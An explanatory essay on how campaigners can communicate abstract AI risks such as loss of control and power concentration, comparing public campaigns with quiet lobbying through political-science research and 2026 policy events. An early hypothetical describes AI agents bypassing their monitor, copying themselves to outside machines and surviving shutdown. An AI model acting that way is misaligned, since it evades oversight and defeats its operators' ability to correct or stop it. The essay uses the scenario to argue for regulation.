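# Communicating abstract AI risks to the public before laws exist

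## What makes some AI risks hard to communicate

Proximate harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a lost job or a fake nude picture of a classmate, are easy to describe because people already see them or expect them in their own lives. An abstract AI risk is a possible harm that most people have not experienced and cannot easily picture. Two such risks, loss of control and concentration of power, recur in the political debate of 2026, and few binding rules address either.

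Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. In the 10 Downing Street press release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, describes the opposite in plain language when he asks for AI that does what people want, where "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

In a hypothetical case, a software company has a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) work on its next model. The agents find that a monitoring program slows them down, so they bypass it. By the time engineers notice weeks later, the agents have rewritten much of the code that the monitoring depends on and copied themselves to rented machines elsewhere. When the engineers try to shut the agents down, some of the copies keep running.

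Events like the first half of that story have already happened. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's minister for AI, described several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which operators gave an agent a task, left it alone for hours or days, and found that it had taken consequential actions they never intended. Some campaigners already call these "loss-of-control incidents", but they don't meet the stricter definition because people could still step in afterwards.

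Concentration of power is the risk that AI gives a few companies, officials or states economic or political power that others cannot check. Suppose a government moves its tax audits, benefit decisions and police analysis onto AI systems from one supplier. That work used to take tens of thousands of civil servants, some of whom would have refused an unlawful order or told a newspaper about it. Now a minister and the supplier can change the systems' instructions in an afternoon, and a parliament that wants to object has nobody on the inside to question. This example is also invented, but control of the cloud computing that advanced AI runs on is already concentrated. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of it worldwide.

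People who fear one of these risks often doubt the other. TVW, a Washington state broadcaster, presented both views. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than all humans) built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and says "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". So a communicator who picks one abstract risk takes a side in a dispute among experts, even if the audience doesn't realize it.

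### Why people cannot picture them

Nobody remembers a full-scale case of AI escaping human control or concentrating power. The incidents of 2026 help a little, but it is easy to read too much into them. In late November, a cyberattack crippled the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it. An attack by someone using AI tools is serious, but it isn't evidence that a system escaped human control. Concentration of power, by contrast, has plenty of precedents (Tran mentions the railroads, which Congress once forced to give up their coal businesses), and they make the AI version sound like one more story about big companies.

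Neither risk has a victim whom a speaker can name. By contrast, the European Union's newest AI ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen could say in one sentence that the victims are mainly women and girls. If people lose control of AI, everybody is a victim, which makes it hard to picture anyone in particular.

The timing of these risks is even harder to communicate. Andy Burnham's warning rested on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that capabilities could outrun oversight. Much of its worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with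 little or no human involvement. According to the letter, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports via Politico, signs of this process may appear only once it has begun. Communicators who name a year invite ridicule if it passes quietly, but a policy of waiting for visible signs may fail.

Some AI risks are also hard to communicate because no single decision causes the harm. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, published a warning that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and wrote that avoiding this would probably take changes by "the whole industry". The statistician Will Fithian, whom the progressive news site Common Dreams quoted, pointed out that Wang had not promised that Meta itself would slow down. Each laboratory can cite its rivals as a reason not to slow down, and each government can cite China or the United States. Power also concentrates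 without any single decision, through contracts and mergers that each look reasonable when they are signed. Campaigners therefore have no obvious culprit to blame and often no obvious demand to make.

### Dread and the unknown

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the standard account of why people fear some hazards but not others. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate many hazards on many qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether one accident could kill many people at once. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. *Dread* combines a perceived lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The *unknown* dimension covers hazards that are new, unobservable, and poorly understood by science, and whose harm is delayed.

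Dread is the more important of the two factors. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier lay people judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgements instead followed expected deaths per year, which is why the two groups disagreed about nuclear power. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a panel of experts ranked it 20th.

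The public also worries less than experts about some risks. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In Roper polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower, and chemical waste disposal and water pollution highest. Radon is a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Because it is invisible, it should score high on the unknown dimension, but it comes from the ground, with no company to blame, and kills people one at a time. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list of such factors that Slovic reviewed, gives a similar contrast. West Nile virus frightened people in some areas because it was new and much discussed, while fear of particulate air pollution stayed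 low relative to scientists' estimates of the danger because the pollution is chronic and few people are aware of it.

Loss of control seems likely to score high on both of Slovic's dimensions, because it involves a lack of control by definition, the feared result is a catastrophe, and the mechanism is new and hard to observe. On Slovic's account, people should find it terrifying. That prediction probably doesn't carry over to the public, because his respondents had a list of hazards in front of them. The dimensions describe how people react to a danger they already have in mind, and they may never think about an abstract risk. Concentration of power is closer to particulate air pollution, since it is slow and chronic and has no body count. These placements are inferences from the two dimensions, and a survey could overturn them. If they are right, communicators need to help people imagine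 loss of control without exaggerating the danger, and to make people feel that concentration of power is a problem at all.

AI also fits the older research badly because experts could point to estimated deaths from radon but have only judgements about loss of control. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by the group AI Impacts gives "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. No data on deaths can settle this disagreement, so a communicator cannot treat public opinion as an error for experts to correct.

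### Worried, but voting on prices

"The public cares about AI risk" can mean at least five things, and campaigns go wrong by measuring one and claiming another.

A bus driver in Ohio, also invented, has heard that AI agents broke into companies' computers over the summer, so she is aware of the issue. She is also concerned, and tells a pollster that such things worry her very much. When the pollster asks which issues matter most to her, she names food prices, then rent, then her mother's care, and AI comes around eighth. Its salience, meaning its importance compared with other issues, is therefore low. She sincerely supports a law that would make companies test their models before release, but expressing that support requires nothing of her. She takes no action on AI. She has never written to a representative about it, and in November she votes for the candidate who promises cheaper groceries,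 without knowing where either candidate stands on AI.

A survey respondent's answer that she is "very worried" would look good in a press release, but a legislator who fears losing a seat has good reason to ignore it and ask how much the issue matters to her compared with other issues, and whether she would act on her worry.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 complicate her case without overturning it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The result may overstate how much AI itself mattered to voters, because the question combined it with data centres, the buildings full of computers on which it runs, and the political quarrel over data centres is largely about electricity bills. The bus driver could have honestly answered yes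 and still have voted on prices.

An issue can become more or less salient to politicians too. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the *Financial Times* judged that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July with a focus on household concerns. By the start of December he had made it the main goal of Britain's coming year leading the G20 group of large economies. He had surely heard of AI risk in July, but by December he gave it a higher priority.

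### Before regulation is possible

A rule is in the period "before regulation is possible" while it lacks the votes to become binding. Other AI laws may already exist during that period, and by December 2026 there were a fair number, though they were unevenly spread.

In the EU, the AI Act has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025 and has regulated providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission gained the power to fine those providers in August 2026, while an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to August 2028. A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December, with fines of up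 to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In the United States, the states do most of the legislating and enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, by an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's SB 53 covers transparency and whistleblowers at frontier developers (the makers of the most capable models), and Connecticut added a broad law in 2026. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits, and on 19 November its Democratic co-author outlined a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand. Federal agencies screen new models only under a voluntary arrangement. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, so its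 AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Burnham's announcements of 30 November included a cabinet committee and a promise to pass a cyber security bill, but no frontier AI bill.

The EU comes closest to a binding rule on loss of control. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of the measures above limits how much AI capacity one company may own.

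What "lacks the votes" means depends on the country. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the US House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails on AI, so a strict law on frontier AI would need many Republican votes. There are already votes for addressing some other harms. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026). In Britain the obstacle is the government's position. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,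 No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, and that the government called it the wrong approach.

People who want to shorten that period have two broad approaches. Public-directed communication tries to change what ordinary people know, feel or demand. The March Against AI Extinction in London in November is an example. Policy-community advocacy directly targets legislators, officials, their advisers and the experts they consult. For example, The Future Society and other groups sent an open letter to EU leaders the same month. It asked for full enforcement of the AI Act and for the capacity to verify what companies declare about their own models, a demand that would be hard to express in a slogan.

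Which of the two brings a democratic response sooner, and does the speed make that response worse? A democratic response means that an elected government or legislature takes up the risk and decides on rules for it. Its quality depends on whether the rules fit the risk, can be enforced, and last. A response can come quickly without being good. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, and replaced the law before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained, in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Some sceptics worry instead that talk of AI doomsday will produce rules that suit the largest companies and shut out smaller ones.

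## Choosing between the public and policymakers

A hypothetical campaign might demand that developers of frontier AI tell a regulator within 72 hours when an agent evades its monitoring. This small, technical demand concerns loss of control, and the campaign could try to get it into law by appealing to either the public or policymakers.

Public-directed communication starts by telling people that such incidents happen and that nobody has to report them. Enough people then have to care about this more than about other issues and show it by calling an office or changing their vote, and the legislator has to believe them. After that, an official or lobbyist whom the campaign doesn't control usually writes the clause. People drop out at every step. This route should work best when the demand fits in a sentence, most people already agree with it, and its opponents' influence comes more from money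 than from votes.

Policy-community advocacy starts with the few people who can add wording to a legal text, such as committee staff, ministers' advisers and civil servants who are already drafting something. The advocate has to convince them that the problem is real and give them legally sound wording. They then persuade their bosses, who negotiate over the clause and trade it against others. Voters may never hear of it. This approach ought to work best when a bill is already moving and no powerful group objects, but AI companies object to many rules and talk to the same staff.

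### Who wins when nobody is watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper built a general theory on that difficulty. He studied the rules on corporate control, meaning who may buy a company and on what terms, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, and business elites in all four countries generally got the ones they preferred, according to the blog post *Quiet politics* (2011). Culpepper attributes this to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. A legislator gains little by mastering takeover law if no voter will ask about it, so she leaves it to people who already know it, most of whom work for companies.

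Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Politics becomes noisy when many voters take a sustained interest, which gives the legislator a reason to form her own view. His closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

AI seems to fit this account even better than takeovers do, because developers hold most of the knowledge about their own models. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) expect US policy to favour the industry by default as long as the public ranks AI low among its concerns. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a stake in the claim. They also point to new super PACs that aim to elect opponents of AI regulation, which suggests the industry doesn't rely on deference alone.

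Business can still win when an issue draws public attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper describes a Swiss popular initiative for an inheritance tax. Business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, the press repeated the claim, and opinion swung against the initiative. But Swiss business was also united against initiatives on executive pay and immigration, and lost both. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it, too, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

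It also matters whether companies agree with each other. When the British government made clear after the financial crisis that it would restructure the large banks, each bank began fighting for its own exemptions instead of lobbying with the others. AI developers are divided too. In its advice on writing to representatives, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on AI risk, says the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly backed "pacing the frontier". A campaigner may be able to use that division without drawing public attention to the issue.

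Quiet politics can also work for groups other than business. Danish trade unions use the same private dealing to good effect, and a safety institute that ministers trust could do so too. Populists, whose politics Culpepper calls "high-volume, low-content noisy politics", attack deference to expertise. This weakens business lobbyists, but presumably it also weakens the scientists who warn about loss of control.

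### Whether governments follow opinion

Culpepper explains why attention should matter. How often governments actually do what the public wants is a separate dispute, and a long one.

The best-known evidence against relying on the public is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then compared how much the outcomes depended on the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and powerful interest groups. The views of middle-income people had almost no effect once the views of the other two groups were held constant.

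*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalyses Gilens and Page's data and finds that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. When two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to tell with much confidence from statistics which one the government is following. Gilens and Page also measured what people told pollsters, whether or not anyone had organised them, so their result doesn't show what campaigns can achieve.

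Opinions on AI may differ by income, since Trippenbach and colleagues found optimism about it concentrated among men and the better off. If so, campaigners can't rely on rich people agreeing with them to get the policies they want.

Paul Burstein had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of 30 studies. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and more strongly when the issue was salient. Three years later he argued that such estimates run too high, because researchers tend to study issues that the public already cares about. That correction matters a great deal for abstract AI risk, because the public has no settled view on most legislative proposals and would have none on a 72-hour reporting rule.

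More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a systematic review by Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021) in which the answer varied with the method and the statistical model. Lobbyists and voters may also conflict less than they appear to. The working paper *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) covers the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, and finds that conservative groups mostly lobby legislators from conservative districts. In its model, lobbying moves legislators' votes slightly towards what their districts want. However, the paper uses campaign contributions as a crude proxy for lobbying contacts, and none of its four policy areas resembles frontier AI.

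Ken Kollman argues in *Outside Lobbying* (1998) that groups with access to legislators still have reason to campaign publicly, because public campaigns show legislators how much their constituents care and can make constituents care more. This display is credible because a group whose cause interests few people has to spend heavily to produce a few letters, and legislators can tell. A poorly attended march may therefore be worse than no march, since legislators can infer from it that ignoring the issue is safe.

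Studies of the European Union support Kollman's emphasis on popular positions. Dür and Mateo (2014) traced how citizen groups defeated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on counterfeit goods and online copyright that the EU and most of its governments had already signed. After protests in early 2012, the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) looked at 70 proposed EU laws and found that business was less successful than citizen groups, largely because it was defending the status quo against a Commission that wanted new rules. Their comparison leaves out anything companies achieved before the Commission published its proposals, when quiet lobbying may matter most.

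The treaty's opponents only needed Parliament to reject it, and a campaign against superintelligence has a similarly simple demand. The 72-hour rule needs someone to define "evades", name a regulator and set a penalty, which a crowd can't do.

### What happens when constituents call

In 2011 a coalition in Michigan wanted a state law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran an experiment within the coalition's campaign, randomly assigning state legislators to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or to none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short script and, if they agreed to help, connected them to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

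More calls made no detectable difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. This is consistent with Bergan's earlier New Hampshire experiment, *Writing your representatives*, which reports a 20-point effect from about three emails per legislator.

These effects are large for so little work, and AI campaigners like to cite them, but they would probably be smaller for AI risk. The estimate is also rough, because Michigan has only 148 state legislators. Bergan warns that bullying got little media coverage, that the parties had no clear positions on it, and that he would expect smaller effects on a publicised and polarising issue. The script began with Matt Epling, a boy who killed himself after older students assaulted him, and it asked for one vote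 on one bill. Campaigns about abstract AI risk have no such case to describe, and often no bill. A few groups opposed the Michigan measure, but no industry was spending heavily to stop it.

Congress is also harder to reach than a statehouse. Members typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. *Writing your representatives* includes a model that scales the state results up to the federal level and estimates that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. This estimate depends on guesses about how the effect shrinks, but it is a reason not to assume from the Michigan result that 22 calls can influence Congress.

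Personal effort seems to matter more than the number of messages. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member, and it advises against form letters. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to constituents, so the comparison between personal and mass-produced messages is more believable than the 90% figure.

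*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments on in-person briefings, conducted with three real lobbyists in two US state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about pending bills. This did not make legislators significantly more likely to support the bills in public in any of the experiments.

One of the four studies also tested whether it mattered who delivered the information. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who lobbied on veterans' issues briefed some legislators face to face, and a member of the legislature's own staff gave others the same information. Legislators whom the lobbyist was due to brief cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in question, compared with 26.7% for those assigned to the staffer and 16.3% for the control group. Adjusting for which bills each group happened to get reduces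 the staffer's advantage to about 4 points. The information could persuade legislators, but they seem to have discounted it when it came from a lobbyist.

The other three experiments tested a narrow form of lobbying. They relied mostly on emails and measured whether legislators posted a tweet. In the last one, no legislator in either group did. None tested a relationship built over years, which is what lobbyists say they sell. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to them in the capitol. An AI safety group might therefore get more from one committee researcher who trusts it than from forty meetings with members.

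### The climate bill that insiders wrote

Both sides of this argument cite cap and trade, a system in which the government caps total carbon emissions and companies trade permits to emit. In 2007 several large corporations and environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, to get a national system through Congress. They published a detailed blueprint in January 2009, and in June the House passed a bill by 219 votes to 212. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on passing one because no version had a prospect of getting 60 votes.

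In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) blames a strategy of bargaining among insiders while the Republican Party was moving sharply to the right. The bargain was also lopsided. A company could negotiate a favourable bill inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the same bill. The environmental groups relied entirely on a deal and couldn't attack its weak points without destroying it, so they kept making concessions.

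The climate campaign did try to reach the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year, and another group spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. But the advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" and said little about the bill. The campaign left the bill's contents to insiders and wanted only general approval from the public. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans told the pollster Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents' claim that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year was much easier to grasp.

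Skocpol compares this with health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. The coalition Health Care for America Now had $47 million over two years, far less than the climate campaigns had. It spent the money linking unions and community groups in dozens of states, and all of these organizations had signed up to the same detailed principles. The coalition demanded a public insurance plan, and when that became impossible, it dropped the demand and pressed wavering Democrats to pass the rest. The campaign for cap and trade had nobody in the districts to apply that kind of pressure.

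Skocpol's report drew many replies. Joe Romm, writing in Grist, put 60% of the blame on the opponents of action, such as fossil fuel companies and their allies in the Senate, and 30% on the media. He also thought that President Obama could have forced the bill through with 51 votes. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule that procedure out. Eric Pooley, who had written about USCAP as a journalist and later joined the Environmental Defense Fund, defended the coalition, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

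David Roberts made the more damaging criticism in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*. He accepted that the radicalisation of the Republican Party had doomed the insider strategy, but doubted the lesson Skocpol drew from HCAN. He wrote that without the filibuster, or with the recession at a different time, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's savvy. A reply in TIME argued more bluntly that the bill could not have won 60 votes in 2009, whatever anyone did. It quoted George Voinovich, a former Republican senator: "If Obama was for it, we had to be against it."

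The critics are right that the comparison is weak causal evidence, because it has only two cases and they differ in more than strategy. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades and promised people insurance, while carbon caps would have raised their energy bills. The Washington insiders Skocpol interviewed dismissed HCAN's efforts, and her view that it was crucial is an inference. There is better support for her narrower claim that the climate groups spent heavily to raise public concern but gave the public nothing to ask for. Mike Tidwell, a climate organiser, recalls the same problem in Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, where he says people in church basements couldn't follow the bill and saw no direct benefit in it.

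A large advertising budget and rising levels of reported concern would be weak signs that a campaign about AI is making progress. A more informative sign would be that supporters in a given district can say what they want their representative to do.

### The record on AI so far

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of the main laboratories signed it.

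No major laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium, but governments took other steps in 2023. In July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. In October President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. In November Britain brought 28 countries and the EU together at Bletchley Park and founded what is now the AI Security Institute.

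It is hard to tell how much of this came from the letter and the statement, since ChatGPT had already alarmed officials and the EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The public seems to have played a small part. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that the statement and similar warnings raised public interest in regulation, and online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide spread in August 2025. Searches are a limited measure of interest, but both documents probably worked as advocacy to policymakers, conducted in public. Their famous signatories made it respectable for officials to take up a strange subject.

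The argument reached California's legislature with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. Geoffrey Hinton and a group of Hollywood actors supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of the state's Democrats in Congress opposed it. Both sides published polls, and the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out models by their size rather than the risk of their use.

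In Culpepper's terms, the fight over SB 1047 was noisy in Silicon Valley and probably quiet in Fresno, so Newsom could veto the bill at little political risk. He then asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, a transparency and whistleblower law without SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. Supporters of quiet work can fairly claim credit for SB 53, but Newsom probably wouldn't have asked for the advice if SB 1047 hadn't first reached his desk.

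ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, addresses both the public and policymakers. Between November 2024 and August 2026, it briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaign. The group says most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or its risks, and it credits the support partly to thousands of messages from constituents.

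These are the group's own counts, and nobody has compared the lawmakers it briefed with similar lawmakers it didn't brief. The counts show that politicians will publicly support an unusual position after a meeting and some letters, which takes far fewer resources than a mass movement, but they don't show that this support leads to law. The British government refused when more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence.

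In the United States, bargaining between the government and companies produced the White House accord of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It was reached quickly and covers most of the leading American developers, which no US statute had done. But the voluntary commitments of 2023 were also reached quickly, and three years later the federal government was still asking companies for voluntary commitments.

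### The case for working quietly

On some questions, working quietly with policymakers is clearly better than going to the public, and a campaigner would be wrong to conclude from Culpepper that it is naive.

Appealing to policymakers is faster than appealing to the public when somebody in office is willing to act. Biden's executive order on AI came seven months after the pause letter, whereas a mass movement takes years to build and may peak at the wrong moment. People who think dangerous systems could arrive within a few years have a strong reason to talk first to policymakers who can act now.

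Rules about frontier AI also depend on details that only specialists can settle. If a rule covers models above a certain amount of computing power, developers may get the same capability with less. If "incident" is defined too broadly, the regulator gets more reports than it can handle, and if it is defined too narrowly, companies report nothing. When a test shows that a threshold was wrong, an insider can change it more easily than a movement that has publicly campaigned for it.

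Public campaigns can also polarise an issue, which is a reason to work quietly with policymakers. Skocpol's history contains evidence for this, though her conclusion tends to obscure it. After Gore's film and a major UN report, more Americans came to see global warming as a serious threat in 2006 and early 2007. This success provoked opponents into an organised, deliberate effort to spread doubt, and Republicans who had once favoured carbon caps, such as John McCain, later abandoned them. A dull reporting duty in a larger bill gives opponents little reason to organise.

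In Skocpol's data, Republicans and Democrats in Congress were splitting on environmental votes well before their voters split on the environment, and the gap in Congress was always larger. So staying quiet in public doesn't keep an issue out of party politics if donors and party leaders have already taken sides, as they have begun to do on AI.

Quiet victories can also be small and easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and few voters knew that it existed. The climate writer Bill McKibben, replying to Skocpol in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, argued that partial measures help in healthcare, but that global warming has a time limit, and after long delay the easy first steps no longer do enough. People who expect dangerous AI soon face the same problem. Their need for speed favours working through insiders, but insiders seldom win rules that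 cost powerful companies a lot.

Supporters of climate action in the US never settled whether to focus on the public or on policymakers. Nisbet (2019), in *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, describes one camp that wanted a mass movement behind the Green New Deal and another, led by Nancy Pelosi, that preferred a series of smaller bills with a better chance of passing. In 2022, Congress passed a large climate law that relied on subsidies, using a Senate procedure that requires only a simple majority.

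### Finding out why the votes are missing

The choice between addressing the public and addressing policymakers should depend on why a rule lacks votes. If legislators don't know about the problem, briefings are the cheapest remedy and a national advertising campaign would be a waste. Working quietly with policymakers also makes more sense when a bill is already moving, when a clause costs companies little, or when companies in the industry disagree with each other.

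Sometimes legislators understand the problem but judge that opposing the industry is riskier than doing nothing. More information won't help much then, but public pressure might, if most people already lean towards supporting action and the demand is simple. Limits on how much AI capacity one company may own probably face this obstacle, because the companies they would restrict have the best access to legislators. If a president or a party leadership is firmly opposed, as in Washington in 2026, letters and briefings may both fail until an election changes who holds office.

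Most campaigns will need to address both the public and policymakers, and the evidence suggests that the public demand and the legal text should be the same demand at two levels of detail. For the invented rule, supporters could ask that companies "report it when an AI slips its controls", while a lawyer argues with committee staff over which incidents count. Cap and trade lacked this link, and AI policy often does too. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, says that her coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups has made progress on AI guardrails in California, but that the left has failed to take this advocacy to the public.

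A few constituents in the right districts may be more useful than a large national audience. The Michigan experiment suggests finding twenty people who live in a committee member's district and asking them to call the member in the week before a vote and speak in their own words. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a digest from an education advocacy group, recommends bringing constituent surveys, academic sources and examples from other places to meetings with officials. It also notes that constituents and donors get meetings more easily.

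It makes sense to brief policymakers before campaigning to the public, so that legislators already have a bill to support when constituents call. Early briefings can also put pressure on politicians, who, according to 80,000 Hours, particularly fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. A dated briefing proves they were warned, but this only works if someone outside government is prepared to bring it up.

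One reason to have different organisations campaign in public and negotiate with policymakers is that a group that meets a minister every week will hesitate to attack her in public. Similarly, the environmental members of the US Climate Action Partnership couldn't attack their own bill. Health Care for America Now could press harder because it wasn't negotiating, but it stayed close enough to the negotiators to know when to give up the public insurance plan and ask for the vote.

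## Setting a goal and testing messages against it

The campaign for a 72-hour reporting rule needs a goal specific enough to show whether it succeeded or failed. "Raise awareness of loss of control" is too vague, because almost any result would count as success. A usable goal specifies whose response should change, at which level (awareness, concern, salience, support or action), by how much and by when. For example, the campaign could pick districts whose representatives sit on the committee that handles the bill. The goal could be that, by the end of April, the share of adults there who name AI among their five most important issues has risen five percentage points more than in similar districts.

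The choice of level deserves the most thought, because Americans already agree with the campaign on some levels and hardly respond on others.

### Wide agreement, low priority

Awareness is the hardest level to measure from published polls. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But someone can use a chatbot every day without hearing that AI agents can evade their monitoring. Most pollsters also name the risk in the question, so a respondent who had never thought about it can still say it worries her. To measure awareness, a campaign has to ask an open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", before it mentions any risk.

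Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is useful for tracking concern because it reports answers to a question whose wording hasn't changed. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults kept climbing and reached 55%. However, a question about "daily life" probably makes people think of jobs and phones more than of losing control of AI.

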